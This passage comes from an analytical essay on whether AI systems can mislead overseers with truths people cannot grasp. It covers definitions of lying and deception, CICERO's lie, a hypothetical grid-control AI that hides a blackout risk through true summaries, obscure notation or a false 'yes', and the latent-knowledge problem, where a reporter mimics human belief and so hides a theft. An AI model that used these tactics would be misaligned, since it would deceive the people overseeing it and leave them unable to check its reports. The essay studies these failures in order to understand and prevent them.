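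The same thing happens on a smaller scale in everyday reasoning. Suppose there are 100 people in a room and 99 houses on a street, and each person lives in exactly one of those houses. Then at least two people share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof that didn't mention numbers or sets would probably take more than a hundred million symbols. People who know no mathematics tell him that inferences like this are obvious. But someone who refuses on principle to believe in numbers and sets would find it hard to explain how she knows the conclusion is true.

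Even ordinary lemmas can make a proof enormously shorter. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured proofs in mathlib, the main human-written library for Lean, and found that some would be between $2^{300}$ and $2^{450}$ times as long if the intermediate results were written out in full wherever they are used. In a random sample of projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs, Aryal found that the proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% in mathlib. Reviewers polish mathlib's proofs before accepting them, so this is not quite a fair comparison between AI and human authors. Still, it suggests that some of the length that makes a proof too long for a person to follow may come from the way an AI system wrote it, and that someone could remove that length without any new idea.

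Gödel's result covers infinitely many statements but not all of them, so a long argument may have no short version. A short proof is also not always worth having. One could adopt the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in a single line, but nobody would understand it any better. Boolos's short proof is satisfying because people already grasp the idea of counting up from 1 and have good reasons to trust it that don't depend on $f(5, 5)$. If an AI system shortened a proof by assuming an unfamiliar principle, people would also need reasons to believe the principle.

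People also can't easily tell when to stop looking for a better concept. Many proofs in arithmetic depend on choosing the right property to prove by induction, which means showing that the first number has the property and that whenever a number has it, the next one does too. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) observes that, for a wide class of statements, no general method can calculate how complicated that property might have to be. So if people have tried all the simple properties and failed, a more complicated one may still work.

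### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI must be incomprehensible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the limits are much firmer than this. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that people will be unable to fully understand some of the accurate explanations they do receive. He calls these impossibility results. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between calling something impossible because it has been proved so from stated axioms and calling it impossible only because the speaker can't see how to do it. Several of Yampolskiy's steps start from theorems that prove something impossible in the stricter sense, but it is much less clear that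 these theorems have any bearing on explanations.

One of these steps uses the hierarchy of formal languages that Chomsky described in the 1950s. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises the language if it can tell which strings belong. The simplest machines, finite automata, have a fixed amount of memory. No finite automaton can check whether every opening bracket has a partner when brackets can be nested to any depth, because it would eventually run out of memory to count them. A machine with an unlimited stack of memory can do this, and more powerful machines can recognise languages that this one can't. Yampolskiy reasons that people are in practice a restricted kind of machine, and that a superintelligent system would in practice belong to a higher class. It could then produce explanations that people could not comprehend.

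But every real computer has finite memory, so by the strict definitions an AI system is a finite automaton too. Yampolskiy more or less concedes this when he says that people and superintelligent machines would be in the same class if they had infinite time. They would differ in size, which the hierarchy does not measure. A finite automaton can also handle brackets nested ten deep. The theorem shows only that it fails on some strings, which is no reason to think that an explanation given to an overseer would be like one of those strings. People can also use paper, and most would understand why brackets have to come in pairs even if they lost count at the fortieth.

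Yampolskiy next supports his argument with Arthur Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem. Charlesworth asked whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Charlesworth describes his theorem as the first to imply that no agent, human or artificial, can satisfy "a rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge". Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself.

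If Charlesworth is right, there is a real limit on any agent's ability to give a complete, deductive account of itself. But colleagues explain their reasons to each other without such an account, and a system that cannot comprehend itself as a whole might still give the right reason for one of its decisions. The limit also does not automatically apply to what others can work out about the agent.

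Yampolskiy also argues that some possible minds have far more states than a human mind, so no human mind could represent each of those states separately. Similarly, an explanation is useful only if it is simpler than the system it explains, but no method can shorten every string of symbols without losing information. Some decisions will therefore have no explanation that is both shorter and complete. These limits mean that people can't predict everything a sufficiently complicated system will do by simulating it in their heads, but they can understand many things without doing so. For example, the air in a cathedral can be in far more states than anyone's brain, yet people know why the warm air collects under the roof.

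Yampolskiy's last formal step uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that if a system of axioms is consistent, is rich enough for arithmetic, and has a definite procedure for recognising its axioms, then it cannot prove some true statements about numbers. Yampolskiy proposes to match an AI system's decisions with statements about numbers, and explanations of those decisions with proofs. Since some true statements have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

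This depends entirely on how one does the matching, and Yampolskiy says he does not claim it would preserve meaning. If it doesn't, we can't conclude anything about an idea from the statement it is matched with. A restaurant could match the dishes on its menu with statements about numbers, and the tomato soup might get an unprovable one, but the chef could still explain the soup. Some translations do preserve meaning. "This program will never switch off both power lines at once" is equivalent to a statement about numbers, if the program runs forever on a computer with unlimited memory. For any given set of axioms, there will be programs for which some such statement is true but unprovable. That limits our ability to predict all the behaviour of all programs, but it does not show that any particular output lacks an explanation. An output that comes with a valid proof isn't one of the unprovable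 cases, and a stronger system of axioms can often prove what a weaker one cannot.

Yampolskiy's chess example seems to count against him. In it, a program sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. This fits Yampolskiy's description of an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision is correct, though it leaves out almost everything that happened inside the program. When he argues from compression, he expects an explanation to include all the information relevant to how the system reached its decision, but an overseer often needs only the proof that the move is good.

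The most persuasive part of Yampolskiy's paper does not use theorems. He points out that parents who explain to a five-year-old where babies come from have to simplify drastically, and thinks a superintelligent system might have to do the same for even the cleverest adult. He may well be right, but a five-year-old who hears about a seed and an egg can learn about DNA at fifteen, so the idea is out of her reach only in practice. Yampolskiy also expects that people could not understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. This seems to be little more than a guess, since IQ scores compare people with one another and no one knows what a concept of that difficulty would be like.

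### Whether a summary keeps what matters

Even a purely practical limit leaves most overseers depending on summaries. Yampolskiy imagines a mortgage lender whose AI system uses a hundred facts about each applicant. A full account of how it weighed them would be no use to anyone, so its explanation might include only the one or two that counted most. He objects that the other facts also contributed, and that the decision might have been different without them.

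A summary that leaves out most of the facts behind a decision may still be adequate. Suppose the system refuses an applicant a loan and explains that her debts are too large for her income. That could be all she needs to decide whether to pay off her car loan before she applies again. But a regulator who suspects the lender of treating some neighbourhoods unfairly would need to know what part her postcode played, and the postcode might be among the ninety-eight facts that the system didn't mention. The summary would then be useless to the regulator. A summary is adequate for someone only if nothing missing from it would change what they ought to do.

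The regulator can check some of this without understanding the system, by sending it invented applications and seeing whether the answers change. If each of the ninety-eight missing facts were a simple yes or no, she could reverse them one at a time in 98 tests, and two at a time in another 4,753. Trying every combination would take about $3 \times 10^{29}$ tests. So she has to guess which combinations are worth trying, much as the electricity company's engineers had to guess which conditions to simulate. An engineer who hears that the new grid settings "move demand away from the early evening" may not know enough to ask about a hot evening with one line down.

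If nobody can in practice understand the whole of a system, an overseer who reads an AI's summary of it has no human expert to ask whether the summary is safe to act on. She can ask another AI, if she has some reason to trust it. Otherwise she has to take the word of the AI that wrote the summary, and a summary can mislead her even when every sentence in it is true.

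## How an incomprehensible truth differs from a deception

A person can lie or mislead without doing the other. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon surveys attempts to define both in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). No definition of lying is universally accepted. Under the most widely accepted one, a person lies if she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending him to believe it.

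A lie in this sense can turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner tells them the man is in the cemetery, believing this to be false, but the man happens to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where the man was.

A speaker can also mislead people by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. For example, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had glandular fever for the past fortnight. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Mary hasn't lied, but if John concludes, as she hopes, that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him.

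On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A liar whom nobody believes has therefore only attempted to deceive. People can also deceive without words, as when a householder packs a suitcase in front of the window to make a thief think she is going away. Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and use "mislead" to cover accidental cases too. For example, a speaker might announce a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and a listener might come expecting to hear about C. S. Lewis. The speaker has misled the listener, but most people would not call this deception.

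Withholding information is harder to classify. If I hide part of the newspaper so that you won't read about a distant earthquake, you miss a true belief but don't acquire a false one. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as deception. Their extremely broad definition covers causing or allowing someone to have a false belief or to miss a true one, intentionally or not. Mahon objects that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia has not made the same error as someone who thinks it is Riga. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes the philosopher Joseph Ellin's intermediate position that deliberately withholding information is deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion.

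### Definitions written for AI systems

Most of these definitions refer to what the speaker believes or intends, and it is controversial whether AI systems believe or intend anything. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, partly avoid the problem by separating truthfulness from honesty. For every statement $S$ that a system might make,

$$\text{Truthful:}\quad \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S)$$

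$$\text{Honest:}\quad \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

A system is truthful if it says only what is true and honest if it says only what it believes. Evans and colleagues would rather set standards for truthfulness than for honesty, because people can check a statement against the world without knowing what the system believes. They also worry that if developers reward a system both for being honest and for saying something false, it could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

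Since no system can be right about everything, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is deliberately narrow, and ignores both why the system made a statement and what the listener took from it. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be broadly truthful, which would include being clear, not misleading people with true statements, and being open about the limits of their knowledge, but they think this idea is too vague to enforce.

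A true statement that nobody understands is truthful in the narrow sense, and honest if the system believes it. In practice it might still be judged to violate the truthfulness standard, because evaluators have to estimate how likely it is to be false. Evans and colleagues point out that evaluators who know less than the system can either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of what the system knows, or assume the claims are correct, and leave the system free to lie. As one compromise, they suggest allowing any claim on a question evaluators cannot settle, provided the system includes enough caveats.

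*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. The paper's best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. When its servers failed for ten minutes and another player asked where it had been, CICERO claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply could make a human player trust it more, whatever was going on inside CICERO. The definition also covers chatbots that repeat common misconceptions because developers trained them to imitate human writing. A later survey with a similar title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition from signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. A hoverfly with a wasp's stripes, for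 example, can fool a bird without intending to.

A true statement that nobody understands is not deceptive by itself under Park and colleagues' definition. It would become part of a deception if people regularly drew false conclusions from such statements and this helped the system achieve something other than telling the truth, such as getting their approval.

A third approach does use belief and intention, but defines both by behaviour. Ward and colleagues developed it for structural causal games, which are diagrams of who knows what, who decides what and who gains. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. One agent deceives another about a proposition if:

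1. it intentionally causes the other agent's decision,
2. the other agent has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. it does not believe the proposition itself.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting, so that it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

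Their first example is a small war game. One player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only she knows which. She can defend or retreat. Her opponent sees her choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits him only if she is weak. She scores 2 if he does not attack, and another 1 if she defends when strong or retreats when weak. If a weak player retreats, she reveals that she is weak, so her opponent attacks and she scores 1. If she defends, he takes her for a strong player and does not attack, so she scores 2. She therefore defends whether she is strong or weak. When she is weak, her opponent has a false belief, because he acts as though she were strong and would have attacked if he had known she was weak. If he were certain not to attack, she would retreat and score 3, which shows that she defends to prevent the attack. She therefore deceives him. He still does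 well to trust her, because nine out of ten players who defend are strong.

By this definition too, a true statement cannot deceive anyone about its own content, because a belief in something true cannot be false. It could still help to deceive someone about something else.

### Whether people can be deceived by what they do not grasp

There is an argument that an incomprehensible truth is never a deception. Deceiving someone requires giving her a false belief, and a statement she doesn't grasp gives her no belief in what it says.

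Chisholm and Feehan would reject the first step, since they think keeping people from a true belief can count as deception. But their objection probably doesn't matter when a speaker has done everything it can to explain. A teacher who tries every explanation she knows, and fails, has not kept her pupil from the truth.

The second step is less secure. People often believe things they only partly understand. A patient who hears that she has a prolapsed mitral valve may not know what a mitral valve is but still believe that something is wrong with hers. On the behavioural definition, she might not need to understand even that much. A driver who pulls over when an unfamiliar warning light comes on, and would otherwise have kept driving, arguably believes whatever the light indicates. Similarly, the electricity company's engineers might load the new settings because the system tells them that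 the design meets some condition they cannot understand. If they would have refused had the system told them that the design did not meet it, they in some sense believe the system's claim.

A belief that someone takes on trust from a true statement is also true, even if they don't fully understand the statement. But a false statement can deceive someone who doesn't fully understand it. A mechanic can cheat a customer by telling her that the secondary coupling has failed, even if she has never heard of a secondary coupling and no car has one, because she understands enough to pay him for a repair.

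The traditional definition of lying handles this kind of case badly. It requires the speaker to believe that her listener can understand the statement, so nobody can lie to an infant, or in a language she thinks her listener doesn't speak. Taken strictly, it means an AI system would not be lying if it told the engineers a falsehood in terms it knew they couldn't understand. The system would still meet the definition of deception if it used those terms to give the engineers a false belief, whether or not they understood them.

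### False beliefs about the explanation

People who don't understand a statement at all may still form beliefs about it. Suppose the engineers receive six hundred pages of equations they can't follow, and conclude that the company now has an explanation, that some expert somewhere could check it, and that a design with this much work behind it must be safe. All three conclusions could be false even if every page is true. The short argument shows only that the pages don't deceive the engineers about what the equations mean.

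The system may well have foreseen these conclusions, but it is not obvious whether that is enough to make it a deceiver. Speakers often foresee that they will leave people with false beliefs. A physics lecturer with two hundred students knows from experience that some will leave thinking that heavy things fall faster, however clearly she speaks. Nobody would accuse her of deceiving them, and on the traditional definition she hasn't, because she doesn't intend them to believe something false.

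But suppose one of her students is about to drop something heavy from a roof, and is relying on that mistake to judge when it will land. If she knows this and doesn't correct him, we would think much worse of her. Chisholm and Feehan would say that she has deceived him by omission. Others would say that she failed in a different duty. The difference seems to be that the mistake is now dangerous and she could correct it in a sentence. The engineers' mistake is also dangerous, and the system could correct it just by adding that the six hundred pages will not tell them why the settings work, and that nobody has checked whether they are safe.

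A system might also intend the false conclusions. If it sent the six hundred pages because a thick report tends to win approval, it would be doing much what Mary did with her news about Valentino. Training on human ratings could encourage this, since it rewards whatever looks good to the raters.

### Five versions of the power grid

Suppose the new settings have one unwelcome side effect. On a hot evening with a line down, they keep most of the city supplied by cutting off one district first. The engineers would reject the settings if they knew. The system might present its design in any of these ways:

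- **Full account with a warning.** The system gives its complete reasons and tells the engineers that they will not understand them. It puts whatever it can into plain words, including what would happen to the district.
- **Simplified account.** The system explains that the settings move demand away from the early evening and spread any remaining shortage across the city. It knows that the second part is true on most days but false on a hot evening with a line down.
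- **True summary.** The system describes the savings and the fall in blackouts accurately, and leaves out the district.
- **Obscure account.** The system gives a complete and true account in a notation of its own. It could have written a readable one, but the engineers would then have been able to check it.
- **"Yes, you understand it."** The engineers ask whether they have understood the design. The system thinks that they have not, but says yes.

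In the last four versions, we assume that the system is trying to get the settings approved and regularly behaves this way, and that the engineers go ahead. In the simplified account, the true summary and the false "yes", we also assume that the engineers believe what the system wants them to, and would have refused otherwise. The table shows whether each version counts as lying, deceptive, untruthful or dishonest under each definition.

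| Definition | Full account with a warning | Simplified account | True summary | Obscure account | "Yes, you understand it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying (traditional) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deceiving (traditional) | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it intends a false belief and causes one | Yes |
| Deceiving (Chisholm and Feehan) | Only if someone still draws a false conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
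| Untruthful, narrow sense (Evans and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dishonest (Evans and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Untruthful, broad sense (Evans and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive (Park and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Only if false beliefs regularly follow | Yes |
| Deceptive (causal games) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full account with a warning is close to a pure case of an incomprehensible truth, and it isn't deception under almost any definition. The exception is Chisholm and Feehan's, which includes unintentional deception. Under their definition, if one engineer ignores the warning and decides that he has understood everything, the system has deceived him. That seems too harsh and is a good reason not to judge speakers by their definition, though it may still help track who has come to a false belief.

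A rule against false statements is not enough, because the true summary would satisfy it. Everything in the summary is true and the system believes all of it, so the summary is truthful in the narrow sense and honest. Evans and colleagues recognize that true statements can mislead, and they propose letting users ask follow-up questions. An engineer could ask whether a knowledgeable third party would call the summary misleading. A system that avoids negligent falsehoods would have to say yes, admit that it was unsure, or refuse to answer, and a refusal would be suspicious.

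Honesty and narrow truthfulness lead to the same verdicts throughout the table only because the system is right about the grid and about the engineers. If it wrongly believed that the engineers understood, its "yes" would be honest but untrue. The system might also have no opinion and say "yes, you understand it" without having considered the question. This is much like an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a man who has no idea what state a bridge is in persuades a woman that it is safe when it is dangerous. Some philosophers say that he deceives her even though he never believed the bridge was unsafe. Park and colleagues discuss a related habit in chatbots, which tend to agree with users whether or not the users are right.

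The definitions disagree most about the obscure account. The system says nothing false, and its main aim is to stop the engineers from learning something. On the traditional definition, whether this is deception depends largely on what the engineers believe. If they conclude that the design could not have been explained more clearly, and the system meant them to, it has deceived them. If they draw no such conclusion and load the settings hoping for the best, perhaps it hasn't. The causal-games definition gives a firmer answer because it defines belief by how people act. The engineers load the settings and would not have done so had they known what would happen to the district, so under this definition they believe it won't happen. If the system would have written clearly had approval been certain, then it wrote obscurely to get approval.

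Most people would probably call the obscure account deceptive no matter how the engineers react. This fits the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view that intending to conceal information from someone is intending to be deceptive, even without any plan to make them believe something false. On her view, the obscure account differs from the full one in that the system could have written it more clearly and chose not to, which the engineers can't tell by reading it.

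### Simplifying for someone's own good

Whether the simplified account counts as deception depends heavily on why the system simplified. Suppose it did not care about approval and only wanted the engineers to understand as much as they could. It would still have lied on the traditional definition if it meant them to believe the false sentence. But it would not have deceived them on the causal-games definition, because it would have said the same thing if approval had been certain. Park and colleagues' definition would probably not apply either, since the system was trying to convey as much of the truth as they could take in.

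Some people who write about AI safety argue that motive has to decide such cases, because otherwise everything a very capable system says would count as deception. Almost any statement will make at least one of the listener's beliefs less accurate, and a very capable system could predict some of these changes. If deception means knowingly giving someone misleading information, then the system deceives people whenever it speaks. Limiting deception to statements that mislead someone about everything would not help, because no statement does that.

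A chemistry teacher might tell his class that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, because this is a useful step towards a better theory. Another might say the same thing because he wants to keep selling an out-of-date textbook. The pupils could end up with exactly the same beliefs, but only the second teacher has deceived them. (Motive here means the reason for a particular statement. Byrnes (2024), in *Deceptive AI Deceptively-aligned AI*, warns against confusing a deceptive AI with a "deceptively aligned" one, which is a much more specific idea, usually meaning a system that behaves well during training in order to hide its real goals.)

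The argument is right that we cannot ask for statements that mislead nobody about anything, but it doesn't follow that only motive matters. As with a summary, it is enough if the listener is not left with a mistake that would change what she ought to do. For example, a false belief about the colour of a substation door is harmless, but one about which district will lose power is not. A well-meaning speaker can fail to meet even this much smaller demand.

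The usual comparison is with a parent who tells a child a simplified version of the truth. She means well, and expects the child to ask for more detail later. But she could simplify the truth in many ways, and her choice depends on what she thinks the child will need to know. If she is mistaken about the world the child will grow up in, the mistake will shape what she leaves out. The child can't see this, and someone who could read the parent's mind might also miss it, because they would find only good intentions.

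Some people call a parent's simplification benevolent deception. Others reply that it is deception only if the parent hides that she is simplifying. The second view seems closer to how most people use the word. A speaker who begins with "roughly" or "think of it as" does not intend the listener to take every sentence literally. Mahon discusses a similar case, in which a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". The servant has not lied if both of them know this means that she doesn't wish to see him. But unlike that visitor, who understands what the phrase means, an engineer who hears "roughly" may have no idea how rough the account is.

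The comparison is also too favorable to the AI system in two ways. First, the child can learn the details when she is older, but if an idea is out of reach in principle, people will only ever have the simplified version. Second, the child is not responsible for supervising her parent, whereas the engineers have to decide whether to trust the design, and the system that made it is choosing what they hear about it.

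One could try to prevent deception by giving a system no reason to influence people. Sahbane and colleagues tested this in their war game. During training they cut the link between the first player's move and her opponent's decision, so that she had nothing to gain by appearing strong, and she learned to retreat when she was weak. In a second game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and signals to another, who has to guess it. The first player usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten she gains more from a particular wrong guess. When they cut the link in this game, she learned nothing, because she could score only by influencing the other player. Preventing a system from influencing people would therefore stop it from teaching them as well as from misleading them.

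Sahbane and colleagues also tried a method called shielding, which keeps the link but rejects any new strategy that would deceive the other player in some possible situation. This produced the best honest strategy in both games. They acknowledge that the games are very simple and that checking every situation might be impractical in a larger problem. In the engineers' case, someone would also have to specify in advance what the engineers might be deceived about, and possibly only the system has the information needed to do that.

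### What honesty asks of a speaker nobody can follow

A speaker nobody can follow can easily be honest in the sense Evans and colleagues define, because it only has to avoid saying what it doesn't believe. It could even meet the definition by saying nothing. Anyone relying on such a speaker would want much more from it than this kind of honesty.

First, the system should present its design as clearly as it can. It should not hide the design's effects just because the engineers cannot follow the reasons for it. Patients who take aspirin need to know that it can irritate the stomach, and they can understand this without knowing how aspirin works. Similarly, the system may be unable to explain why the grid cuts off one district first, but it can easily tell the engineers that this happens.

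When the system simplifies, it should also say which questions the simplified account cannot answer. For example, it could tell the engineers that its description is reliable on ordinary days but should not be used to predict what happens when a line is down. A general disclaimer would not help much. Evans and colleagues worry that people will ignore caveats if they surround every statement, as they ignore terms of service. A chat program could automatically ask the system whether it had simplified anything and show the reply in small print beside the answer. Many people would not read it, but an engineer with an important decision to make might.

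The system should also be careful about telling people that they have understood. Saying what it believes is not enough, because a system that benefits from telling people they have understood might come to believe it. It would be better to give the engineers a way to check for themselves. For instance, the system could ask them to predict what the batteries will do at six o'clock on a hot evening, and then run the simulator. If they get it wrong several times, they will know that they haven't understood, even if the system believes they have.

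Follow-up questions can also help, but some obvious ones don't suit ideas that are beyond the listener. Evans and colleagues suggest asking whether the listener would change their mind after researching the subject independently for a day. If the engineers could not understand the design in a lifetime, the honest answer is no, and it would reassure them for the wrong reason. They would do better to ask, "If we understood everything you do about these settings, would we still want to load them?" The answer concerns their own decision, so they can understand it, but they will have trouble checking it because it depends on knowledge they don't have.

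In the worst case, some of the loss might itself be impossible to explain. The system might identify a consequence of its settings that people would care about if they could understand it, but be unable to tell them what it was. It could still report that such a consequence existed. The engineers would learn very little about the grid, but they would know that they were deciding without important information, and they could choose to keep the old settings.

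## Why an overseer may be unable to tell honesty from deception

In the power grid example, we supposed that the system knew about the district and kept quiet. The engineers have only the system's answers, so they can't tell whether it is hiding something. If they try to train it to be honest, they can reward only the answers that seem honest to them, and a system that told them what they already believed could earn the same rewards as an honest one.

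In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check its answers. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally about the world, including anything it doesn't report. Their main example is about whether a diamond has been stolen, a question anyone can understand, so the problem arises even without incomprehensible ideas.

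### The diamond in the vault

The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and a great many locks and other devices. Only an AI system can operate them all. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model called the predictor takes what the camera has shown so far, together with a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcomes look. Developers train another model to imitate their judgements.
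3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

People don't have to understand the actions, which may be far too complicated for them. But the search could find a sequence of actions that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the search selects for high scores, and a good enough picture of a diamond scores as highly as a diamond.

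The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may not work against a sophisticated enough plan. They also dislike people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

They would rather ask the system what happened. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left, the predictor has to account for the picture, so its internal calculations in some sense contain information about the theft. Developers could therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it would also answer honestly about harder ones.

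### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space. The direct translator would find the points where the diamond is and report whether they are in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, which is all the owner wants to know. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's information. It works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

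The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and the tape slips | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless fake video | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

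In the top three rows, both reporters' answers match the labels, so training on these rows favours neither. The reporters differ only in the bottom row, where the label is wrong. If the developers leave such scenes out, the training data can't distinguish the two reporters, and if they include them, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

More labels of the same kind would not help. Training looks for a reporter $R$ that makes the total error

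$$\sum_i \ell\big(R(x_i),\, h(x_i)\big)$$

as small as possible. Here $x_i$ is a question about a particular video and sequence of actions, $h(x_i)$ is the human label, and $\ell$ measures how far the reporter's answer is from that label. The human simulator gives the answer $h(x_i)$ every time, so its error is zero whatever people believe. The direct translator's error is zero only if the people who wrote the labels were never mistaken.

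This doesn't show that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that the most natural strategy for a reporter would be to translate the predictor's knowledge, but they found nothing in the labels to guarantee this. The human simulator may have no aim beyond matching the labels, so whether it would count as deceiving anyone depends on the definition of deception, though the owner would have lost the diamond either way.

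Christiano had earlier called information inaccessible if people cannot check it and a model does not provide it as a by-product of learning things they can check. For example, people can compare a model's predictions of what Alice will say with what she says. The model might make these predictions by representing what she is thinking, but nobody can directly check whether it has her thoughts right. Inaccessible information can be easy to understand. An incomprehensible idea adds a further problem, because people might not understand an honest answer even if they could get one.

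People also can't just ignore whatever they can't check. Christiano imagined a company whose managers based every decision on easily measured results. They would soon use up everything they didn't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality. He feared that people who relied only on facts they could check would similarly lose out to AI systems that also used information people couldn't check.

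### Better labels and other remedies

Christiano and colleagues tested possible remedies with a game. One player proposes a method for training the reporter, and the other tries to describe a possible case in which the method would fail.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video herself. Since she knows what she did, her labels are right even when she fools the watchers. The ordinary human simulator would then make mistakes in training. But a reporter could imitate an ideal watcher, who checks for every trick a person might think of, and match her labels as well as the direct translator does. That reporter would still fail to report a trick that depended on a fact about transistors that no human knew.

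AI assistants might teach people about transistors, for instance through debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The labels would then reflect a much better understanding of the world. However, the reporter could still imitate people who had this help, so the assistants would have to teach people everything relevant that the predictor knew, which might be far too expensive. As Christiano and colleagues point out, training a network to predict how a protein folds may cost much less than training one that can explain why it folds that way. The people writing the labels might therefore be unable in practice to learn some ideas that they could understand in principle.

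Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. This should count against the human simulator, which has to contain a model of a whole person, whereas the direct translator needs only to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the translator becomes more complicated the further the predictor's concepts are from ours, while the simulator only has to be as complicated as people are. A predictor that represents the world as solid objects would be fairly easy to translate, one that represents it as atoms would be harder, and one that represents it as quantum fields harder still. At some point the honest translator would be more complicated than the simulator, and the penalty would favour the simulator. The penalty is therefore least reliable for the systems whose ideas people find hardest to understand.

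Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe any possible case in which it would fail, however unlikely, so the failures they found don't show how often these remedies would fail in practice. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has since formalized the problem and derived impossibility results, though it still invites researchers to propose solutions.

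### When there may be nothing to translate

ARC, the research group that published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the diamond example, the AI's model contains something that corresponds to the human concept, even if it is hard to find. The AI might also use concepts that have no human counterpart.

In one of the report's examples, the overseers wrongly believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether there was miasma. "No" would be true, because miasma doesn't exist, but the overseers might conclude that nothing had spread from one guest to another. Christiano and colleagues would prefer the AI to say yes, even though that is false, because something real caused the pattern that the overseers attribute to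 miasma. The researchers would want the AI to say no if somebody had poisoned the guests.

This rule seems sensible, but even the best answer might not be good enough. An overseer told that there was miasma might open the windows, which would help, or burn incense, which would not. As with the mortgage lender's summary, an answer may be good enough for one decision but not for another, and the AI may not know which decision the overseer is about to make.

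Sometimes the predictor might not represent what people want to know. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts a society's distant future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. If someone asked whether most people would be content, a direct translator would have to work out an answer from those principles rather than look one up, while the human simulator could still give whatever answer a person would reach from the visible evidence. The researchers worry even more about messy cases, in which the model's way of thinking doesn't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

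Honest answers about ideas humans can't comprehend may well be vague. A direct translator might have to say "roughly", "in a sense" or "I can't put this in your terms", while a human simulator could answer with a confident yes. Overseers who preferred clear answers would reward the human simulator, even if they never made a factual mistake. Trusting vague answers more wouldn't solve the problem, because a deceptive system could also learn to be vague.

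### Why the problem covers only clear questions

Christiano and colleagues set most of these difficulties aside. They focus on what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. It does not require an AI to explain new concepts. They also accept that important events might happen that people could not understand or ask about. They would be content for the AI to attribute such events to chance, or to say that something beyond the questioner's understanding had happened.

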